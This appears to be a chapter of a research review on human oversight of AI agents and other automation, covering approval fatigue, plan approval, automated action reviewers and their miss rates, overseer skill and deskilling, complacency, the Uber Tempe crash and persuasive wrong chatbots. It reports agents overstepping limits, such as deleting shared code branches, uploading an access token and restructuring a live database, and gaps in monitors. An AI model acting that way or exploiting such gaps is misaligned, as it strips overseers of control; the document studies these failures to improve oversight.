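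Software can make the problem worse by treating approvals as a lasting preference. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they decide on an agent's requests and surveyed another 115. They conclude that someone who has approved the same request many times may simply be tired, so the software shouldn't infer that they want it approved in future.

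### Approving a plan

A user can instead approve the agent's whole plan before it starts. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a feature that lets users do this, edit the plan, and still step in while the agent carries it out. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. They evidently pay more attention to plans, though many rejections may come from a change of mind about the work rather than a danger the user spotted.

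Approval rates differ between products. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a system called HULA, in which engineers approved 82 percent of the agent's plans. The paper also points out that a list of steps doesn't show which steps depend on the agent's guesses about the existing software.

A plan also can't show what the agent will encounter while carrying it out. In the invoice example, the agent put the wrong rows into the file only after the planning stage, so the user might have approved a sensible plan to check the invoices and send the totals. Plan approval therefore works best with a later check on actions that could cause serious harm.

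### Watching with the power to interrupt

As users gain experience with an AI agent, they tend to watch it work instead of approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic argues from this that experienced users still oversee the agent, because they can intervene when it matters.

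The figures fit that reading but don't establish it. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32 percent of cases. In another 17 percent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic doesn't report how many interruptions prevented harm, or how many harmful actions nobody interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people would watch attentively for that long. *Waypoint* cites interviews in which experienced developers said they rarely monitor agents in real time.

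Even people who do check often miss errors that produce no warning. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people completing programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed the automatic tests, and sometimes had a defect that the tests missed. Participants readily noticed the test failures. They often missed the silent defects because they ran only general checks or misread the evidence, yet they felt highly confident. The ability to interrupt an agent is therefore most useful when errors become visible early. Noticing errors in time to interrupt is harder, as Anthropic acknowledges, when an agent hands parts of a task to other agents working in parallel, because the user no longer sees a single sequence of actions.

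### Actions that nobody can undo

Watching an AI agent is a poor safeguard against actions that do their damage at once. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists mistakes from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted code branches on a shared server, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and others tried to restructure a live database. In each case the model took more initiative than the user intended.

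Such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, and its model classified 0.8 percent as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked for approval only before these would make about eight requests per 1,000 actions, few enough for a person to consider each one. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that developers decide explicitly what oversight each kind of sensitive action needs, including payments, deletions, permission changes, messages to outsiders and anything involving passwords. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a request also show whether the user could reverse the action.

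This approach depends on software recognising dangerous actions. Yan tested a language model that sorted software tools by what they can do, so that a user could forbid a whole category, such as deletion. It failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in forbidden categories. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11 percent but raised the share of unnecessary interruptions from 4 to 7 percent. Whether an action can be reversed also depends on the setting. For example, a developer can restore a deleted file if a backup exists and somebody notices the loss before the backup expires.

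### Does agent design weaken its overseers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents make people worse at overseeing them. Users want the agent to finish a task, but they also have to judge whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, and it repeatedly interrupts with requests for approval. Users therefore come to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do exactly what its plan describes. If the agent rarely needs help, they also know less about what it is doing when they have to step in.

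The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case it can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself, since developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which would make careful review even less likely.

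Some parts of this argument have stronger evidence than others. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants mistook their own confidence for careful checking. But Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as a possibility and don't show that it has occurred in a deployed agent. Some of their evidence that mental abilities decline comes from tasks such as essay writing, which differ a good deal from supervision.

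Their design changes aim to make people think at the moments that matter and leave them alone at others:

- Before an important decision, the software has users record their own view, or asks what assumption their approval rests on.
- For a consequential step, it offers alternatives to choose from, instead of a single proposal to accept or reject.
- Clear limits define what the agent may do alone, and automatic checks cover properties that need no human judgment.
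- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together, so that users can judge related actions as a whole.
- The organisation plants known errors to see whether overseers catch them, and watches for review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same.

They also recommend breaks, rotation and training, which are up to the organisation using the agent. Few of these measures have been trialled with AI agents, and the evidence from other tasks on recording one's own view first is mixed, as the heart-sound trial showed. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike the added effort. They also warn that measuring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may try to improve their scores instead of reviewing well.

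Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Anthropic's data on experienced users suggest that people do change how they supervise, but not that they supervise well. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools will solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues' experiment gives that view some support, but even with the best display they tested, reviewers still approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions.

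A third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have trained AI systems to do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this yet and that training on users' preferences can't replace oversight if users prefer fluent, agreeable answers that discourage them from checking.

### Fewer and better-chosen requests

Developers have meanwhile moved towards asking people for approval less often. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and a separate AI agent reviews its requests to act outside the sandbox. In the paper's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions need review. The reviewer approves 713 and rejects seven. Codex then finds a safer route in four of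 the rejected cases and asks the user about the other three. At 33 seconds per decision, a person would need more than six and a half hours to review all 720 requests, but less than two minutes to review three.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the company had shown to 1,053 testers. The testers refused only six of these commands that the check allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 89.6 percent. People who review as quickly as these testers add almost nothing to such a check, though a more careful person might add a good deal. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents going too far, the check missed 17 percent, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

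Yan's experiment tests whether people decide better when they get fewer requests. In it, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action. For another, an AI model let eight actions run and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. The third group set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action: allow, ask or never.

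| Who decided | Requests per person | Total time | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 142 s | 59.6% |
| An AI model, then the person | 10.0 | 120 s | 53.9% |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 10.9 | 129 s | 39.6% |

The AI model referred every action that it should have to people, who still approved 46 percent of the excessive ones. Fewer requests saved some effort but didn't lead to better decisions. Writing rules didn't help either, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that came back to them. These results may overstate the danger, because some excessive actions were harmless and even welcome. In every group, for example, more than 80 percent of participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Fewer requests are also meant to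 prevent fatigue, but a session of 18 actions is too short to produce much of it. Yan recruited some of the third group separately, so the comparison with that group wasn't fully randomized.

When an agent asks for confirmation can matter as much as how often it asks. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people worked with agents that asked for confirmation either at well-chosen points during a task or only at the end. Confirming along the way cut the time to finish by 13.5 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. An early check can stop an agent from building on a mistake, but these results don't show how much harm the checks prevented.

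Fewer requests can therefore preserve control if each comes early enough, shows the consequence and concerns something the person can judge. The weak point is then the choice of which actions to ask about. OpenAI's reviewer rejected 90.3 percent of the risky actions in an artificial test of overeager behaviour, so it would have let about one in ten go ahead without asking anyone. Trębacz and colleagues say that it can't guarantee security and shouldn't count as protection against a model that hides its intentions. An organisation that uses such a reviewer could have a person check a random sample of its approvals. Checking 50 of the 713 would take less than half an hour at 33 seconds each. The person would find errors only after the agent had acted, so these checks can limit the damage only where someone can still undo it.

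## Expertise, training and the loss of skill

Even when a request reaches the overseer early and shows the consequence, she must be able to judge it. This requires at least knowledge of the task, knowledge of how the particular system fails, and basic abilities such as telling faces apart. An organisation has to select or train for each of these separately.

### Three kinds of competence

Knowing the task raises an overseer's sensitivity (d′) because she can interpret evidence that would mislead a student, such as a calcium deposit that looks like blood.

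In medical experiments, the difference between less and more experienced people is clearest when the AI is wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports that wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 percent among radiography students and by 4.3 percent among qualified radiographers. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), cites an experiment in which the least experienced radiologists were right on 19.8 percent of the cases that the AI got wrong, those with moderate experience on 24.8 percent, and the most experienced on 45.5 percent, still less than half.

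Part of the experts' advantage may simply be scepticism. The qualified radiographers trusted the AI less than the students did, which protects them from bad advice but can also lead them to reject good advice. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay in the journal JAMA, which argues that highly trained experts have the strongest tendency to reject algorithmic advice. Two of the essay's four authors have financial interests in medical AI.

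An overseer who knows the system knows where errors are likely. Suppose the CT tool is wrong on 2 percent of scans overall but on 10 percent of those from a newly installed scanner. If the radiologist has a d′ of 2 and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, her best criterion is 0.79 for the usual error rate and −0.05 for the new scanner. If she knows about the scanner and adjusts her criterion, she would catch 85 percent of the errors on its scans instead of 58 percent, although she sees nothing more in the images. She would also flag 17 percent of the correct outputs instead of 4 percent.

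Knowing an AI's strengths and weaknesses can make people too cautious. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) had 60 people carry out a fast-paced surveillance task with an AI. Some first read about how the AI made decisions and where it was stronger or weaker than a person, some trained alongside it, and the rest had no preparation. Both prepared groups developed sophisticated strategies sooner than the unprepared group. Those who read about the AI did so soonest, but the reading made them so wary of risk that they missed out on high scores. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with structured practice and time to explore.

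An overseer's basic ability limits how much knowledge of the task or the AI system can help. A border officer who struggles to tell strangers' faces apart learns little from comparing two photographs, however much she knows about passports or the matching software.

### Telling faces apart

Police forces often have a person review the matches that facial recognition software suggests. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly 4,000 people's judgments of how similar faces looked with those of six commercial and open-source algorithms. Participants also took a standard test of face recognition. People who did well on the test agreed with the algorithms much more closely. The Lucy Family Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* (2026) reports that they agreed at least 15 percent more often. Agreement sometimes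 also depended on whether the faces were Black or white, but how it did so varied by algorithm.

The study measured agreement about similarity, so it does not show how many false matches people would catch. But weak recognisers are probably wrong more often than strong ones when they reject a match. In CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), Dobolyi says that an average person may be no better than a given model, and that organisations need to measure reviewers' ability as they would an algorithm's.

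A skilled face recogniser can add to an algorithm's accuracy only if the two sometimes disagree, and experts do seem to judge differently from algorithms. In 2018 the US standards agency NIST reported that combining the judgments of one trained face examiner and one top algorithm gave more accurate results than combining those of two examiners, so the examiner and the algorithm must have made partly different errors. A reviewer who sees the software's answer first may judge less independently. *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (2025) cites research in which a system's earlier decision influenced the operator's own.

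### Judges who override an algorithm

Whether oversight helps can depend on who the overseer is. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again if released, and recommends release or detention. The judges often override it.

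The researchers compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved had it released the same share of defendants. Otherwise the comparison would have been unfair to lenient judges, because releasing more defendants leads to more misconduct. The researchers also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases more or less at random, so lenient judges had released the kind of defendant that stricter judges detained, and the researchers extrapolated from those cases.

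On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen at random. The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. *Man and machine* (2026) notes that the study included only 62 judges, so this group is about six people.

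A court could not have identified those six judges from their files. They resembled their colleagues in age, politics and years of experience, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent offence while on release.

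Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode an algorithm's recommendations made worse hires, and many physicians who departed from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat did no better than chance. To find its good overseers, an organisation would need to record the outcomes of their overrides and, where possible, what would have happened without the override.

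### Information the system lacks

A case from a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect shows that an overseer's extra information is most useful when the system's inputs are wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the hotline's call workers, who used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A software fault miscalculated some of the inputs, including families' past contact with child welfare services, so the workers saw some wrong scores. They could still look up the correct history in the agency's records.

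The workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, which limited the effect of the fault. In a follow-up, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that the workers' decisions had moved closer to the tool's assessments after its introduction, so they had not simply ignored it. The reports were also real, and people may take more care over a child's safety than over an invented laboratory case.

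The call workers had an advantage over the bail judges because they could use the records to check a specific fact behind the score. Judges had no similar way to check their impressions of defendants, and most judges in the bail study used their extra information badly. Call workers would lose their advantage if their screens showed only the data the system used.

### Warnings and practice

Organisations commonly prepare overseers by warning them that the system makes mistakes, but everyday experience soon contradicts the warning. A radiologist using a tool as accurate as the best one in Stockholm has about an even chance of reading 50 scans in a row without meeting an error. Practice with real failures should work better, because she learns what an error looks like and that her checks can catch one.

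Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students who ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. A software aid raised the alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told these students afterwards how well they had detected the faults.

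In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80 percent missed it too, compared with 18 percent of those who had practised with failures. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22 percent of the warned students and 18 percent of the practised students missed it. The warned students had learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from training, but learning this way is too late if the first failure injures someone. Each group had only about a dozen students, and because they trained and took the test in one session, the experiment cannot show whether the benefit would last for weeks.

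The benefit also did not carry over to another kind of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74 percent of the students carried out the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who made the wrong repair had opened every reading that disproved the diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check more when the aid reported no fault. Training for the CT tool would therefore need to include both missed bleeds and false flags.

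*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) is more pessimistic, concluding that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the earlier finding if "simple practice" means more hours with a system that works. Even the students who had practised with failures made many errors, so such training seems to reduce the problem without removing it.

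Recent trials with physicians suggest that general courses on AI offer limited protection against bad advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, diagnosed six invented patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did. Physicians given a version with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those given an error-free version. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect them.

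*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested an addition to such training. 72 physicians who had been trained to use AI saw recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, and they scored significantly higher than the other half. The traffic light averaged the ratings of three other language models, so it would probably fail when all the models make the same mistake.

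An AI can also train people. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who had trained with an AI's help and then diagnosed cancer without it were right 71.0 percent of the time, compared with 67.8 percent for people who never had its help. By contrast, in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), a four-week study of people judging news stories, participants did better while the AI was helping them but did not learn to spot false stories themselves. Twenty-seven percent of them believed they had improved when they had become worse. An organisation therefore cannot rely on overseers' own reports that a course has worked.

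### How automation can erode skill

Bainbridge's irony of automation explains why training an overseer once may not be enough. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, including the cases the machine can't handle. Those cases demand more skill than ordinary ones, but people build and keep their skill through ordinary work, which the machine now does. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant had learned the job by hand, but their successors may never do so.

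Mitchell and colleagues extend this concern to AI agents. Someone who learns a task with an agent's help may never acquire the knowledge needed to supervise the agent. Even experienced developers rely too much on an agent when they work in an unfamiliar programming language.

Experiments on learning partly support Bainbridge's concern about successors. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, and 191 of them could ask an AI for the answers. The researchers then took the AI away without warning. On the next three problems, those who had lost it did worse and gave up more readily than the others.

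*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked the AI for help did worse once it was gone, and their results with it led to overestimates of how well they would do alone. A manager who judges overseers by their work with an AI tool could make the same mistake. People who put in more effort gained more skill, but they chose how much effort to make, so the effort may not have caused the whole gain.

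Other results are milder. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which unrestricted AI help harmed high-school students' later performance in mathematics, while a tutor that guided them through the problems largely avoided the harm. It also cites a study that found no later loss of skill. All these experiments tested people who were learning a task or had practised it briefly, so they provide little evidence about whether experts lose skills that took decades to build.

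### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The standard measure of quality is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The AI was on for some days and off for others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

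In examinations without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) before AI was introduced to 22.4 percent (145 of 648) afterward, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. After the introduction, examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which was better than examinations without AI in the same period but no better than the doctors' earlier results. Budzyń and colleagues point out that trials comparing examinations with and without AI may overstate its benefit if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it.

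The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or different patients could account for some of the drop. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The rate also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which would be expected if those high initial rates were partly due to chance. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

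It is also uncertain whether the doctors lost any skill. They had an average of nearly 28 years of experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who were used to the AI became less motivated and less focused without it. Retraining would do little for a doctor who can still recognise adenomas but looks for them less carefully. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

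A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes within each row of the table are comparable.

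| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the conflict with the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some days and not others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. Such fading would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill.

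But the Norwegian trial cannot rule out a real loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, which is almost as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last periods, so normal learning could have hidden some harm.

### Remedies and their evidence

Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short time in every shift or, failing that, having them practise on a simulator. The Polish study gives reason to doubt that short periods of manual control are enough. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did 47 percent of their examinations without it, far more manual work than most employers would allow, yet their detection rate fell. If their problem was attention, unaided work may help only when somebody measures the results and tells the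 doctors how they are doing.

Another approach is to keep overseers thinking while they use the AI. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that people retain skill through the checks they actually make, which implies that a duty to review does not preserve skill if the overseer just clicks "approve". The paper presents no new data on skill, but the experiments with logic puzzles and the mathematics tutor fit its proposal. Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying cognitive forcing as a remedy, but its known benefits concern the decision at hand rather than long-term skill.

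Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to set up procedures that preserve overseers' knowledge of the field. Angelova and colleagues propose teaching the weaker bail judges to focus on the factors that the best judges use, and restricting overrides by those who don't improve. These proposals are sensible, but neither paper tests them.

All of them require an organisation to notice when an overseer's skill is slipping, which takes a long time using routine results. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent in one doctor, a hospital would need about 820 examinations before the fall and as many after it. The Polish doctors did about 42 each in the three months before the AI arrived. At that rate, collecting 820 would take nearly five years. A hospital could find out sooner by testing doctors every few months, without AI, on similar recorded cases with known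 answers, though people may try harder in a test than in daily work.

Another option is to limit who uses the AI. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving it mainly to inexperienced doctors, because only they found more polyps with it. By Bainbridge's argument, though, these doctors' skills are most at risk, since they are still learning to find polyps themselves. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors in the trial did 25 or fewer examinations after they stopped using the AI, too few to show whether they had learned to manage without it.

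## Attention, fatigue and misplaced reliance

Even skilled overseers miss errors when they aren't paying attention. Lost attention was one possible explanation for the falling detection rate in the Polish colonoscopy study, and it often keeps people from noticing when a reliable machine has gone wrong. Overseers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's correct answers.

### How a reliable system produces inattention

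Researchers call it complacency when people check an automated system less than they should. It usually develops gradually. Suppose a radiologist starts by carefully rechecking every scan that the CT tool has read. The best tool in Stockholm made about one error in 70 scans. If each recheck takes two minutes, she spends well over two hours for every error she could find, and she often finds none in a whole shift. Meanwhile, other work, such as answering a surgeon's call about another patient, brings immediate results. Checking the tool seems to bring none, so she spends less time on it.

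The tool is nearly always right, so her shorter check does no harm. With each uneventful day it seems more sufficient, and she shortens it again. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* compares this to learned carelessness, in which people drop precautions because skipping them has not hurt them. When the tool finally misses a bleed, she has barely looked at the scan. Noticing a failure would make her more careful again, as it did the engineering students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, but by now she is less likely to notice one.

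According to the same review, complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Giving those other tasks more time can be sensible, but it becomes complacency when she checks the tool less than its error rate and the harm from a missed bleed would justify. People also monitor a system less well when its reliability stays constant than when it varies. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces this and other standard findings in a computer simulation.

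Complacency overlaps with automation bias, which can cause errors of omission or commission. A radiologist makes an error of omission when she misses a bleed that the tool did not report, and an error of commission when she orders treatment for a calcium deposit that it flagged. Looking at the evidence does not always prevent these errors, because people sometimes follow a machine even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes an experiment on predicting medical emergencies in which more accurate AI predictions improved people's performance by 50 to 60 percent. When the algorithm was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100 percent on the study's measure, even though the data shown with the prediction did not support that prediction.

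### Long watches and lost sleep

Attention also declines during long monitoring tasks, even when nothing else competes for it. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. The volunteers missed more jumps after the first half hour. This decline in vigilance can occur without automation, so it does not depend on experience with a reliable machine.

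Exhaustion comes from too little sleep or too many hours of work, and it affects everything a person does. An exhausted radiologist makes mistakes on the phone as well as at the screen. A radiologist whose vigilance declines may do well for the first 20 minutes, get worse, and recover after a break. A complacent radiologist can be wide awake and do excellent work on other tasks.

The right remedy depends on the problem. Rest helps with exhaustion and short breaks help with vigilance, but a well-rested radiologist who has learned that checking rarely turns up an error still has little reason to check. The rare-target effect is a separate problem, in which the rarity of errors makes even attentive people demand more evidence before they report one.

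### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras.

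According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), while the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The table combines the system's data with the investigators' analysis of her gaze and the car's braking.

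| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|:---:|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would have the pedestrian in view |
| 2.0 | Last moment at which full braking could stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and holds back from braking for one second, without an alert |
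| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away |

The car travelled only about 12 feet between the alert and the impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and react.

The investigators ruled out fatigue. The operator had had time for seven hours' sleep and had been driving for about 45 minutes. She had completed the route 73 times with the software in control, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. On her first loop that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident.

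Uber had removed other protections and relied mainly on her attention in an emergency. The company programmed the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard. It also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking, partly because their radar could interfere with Uber's. When Volvo, the manufacturer, simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed at impact to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators met them routinely and the company trained operators to expect them.

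Each car had carried two operators until the autumn of 2017, when Uber gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. That person had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. Managers could check the videos from inside the cars but did so infrequently, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

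A somewhat earlier alert might not have saved the pedestrian. When the system signalled that it was disengaging about 19 minutes before the crash, the operator took three seconds to take control. At that pace, she would have been too late even if the alert had sounded when the system detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's failure to guard against complacency as a contributing factor. It called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. That explanation is plausible, but a single crash cannot show how much the software's reliability influenced her. She began streaming shortly before the car reached a public road, so she seems to have decided not to watch closely before the software had done any driving that evening. She may have learned from her 73 earlier trips that she could do this without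 consequences.

### Assistants that are always wrong

Frequent errors should reduce trust, but only if people find out about them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had psychology students answer 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The students then discussed five of these with GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model. For the first four, the researchers told the model to always argue for the right answer with some students and for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. Some students were told the right answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. The table shows how many students adopted the model's answer to the fifth question.

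| Experiment | Feedback | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The difference between 38 and 48 percent is not statistically significant. Students switched answers less often overall in the third experiment because the fifth question was the one they were surest they had answered correctly, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one they felt unsure about, so about 40 percent could be expected to switch by chance.

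The instructions had warned students that the advisor might not always be correct. Students in the second experiment rated the consistently wrong model as erring more often than the consistently right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but this did not affect how often they followed it. Trust started high and fell only when feedback revealed mistakes.

These were brief conversations about puzzles with a model instructed to persuade. A tool that only marks a scan has less influence. When Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a one-line hint and gave no feedback, only 16 to 19 percent of students switched. The larger effect of the conversations is more relevant to overseers who can question a chatbot about its own output, because the chatbot can then persuade them to drop a correct objection.

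Doctors in another study saw the results of their decisions and still did not correct their view of the AI. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments that Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues published in *PLOS Digital Health* in July 2026. An AI wrongly labelled some patients with an invented disease as highly sensitive to a treatment and others as less sensitive. In the first experiment, the treatment was moderately effective in both groups. The doctors followed the AI's advice to give the "highly sensitive" patients more doses, and judged the treatment highly effective for that group but only moderately effective for the other. They made the same mistake in the second experiment, where patients recovered just as often without the treatment.

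Viñas attributes this partly to causal illusion, the belief that one event causes another when it does not. The AI's labels could strengthen the illusion by changing whom doctors treat. Suppose each group has 20 patients, 60 percent of whom recover with or without treatment. If a doctor treats 15 patients in the "highly sensitive" group and five in the other, she sees nine treated patients recover in the first group and three in the second. The nine recoveries leave a stronger impression, even though the recovery rate is the same in both groups.

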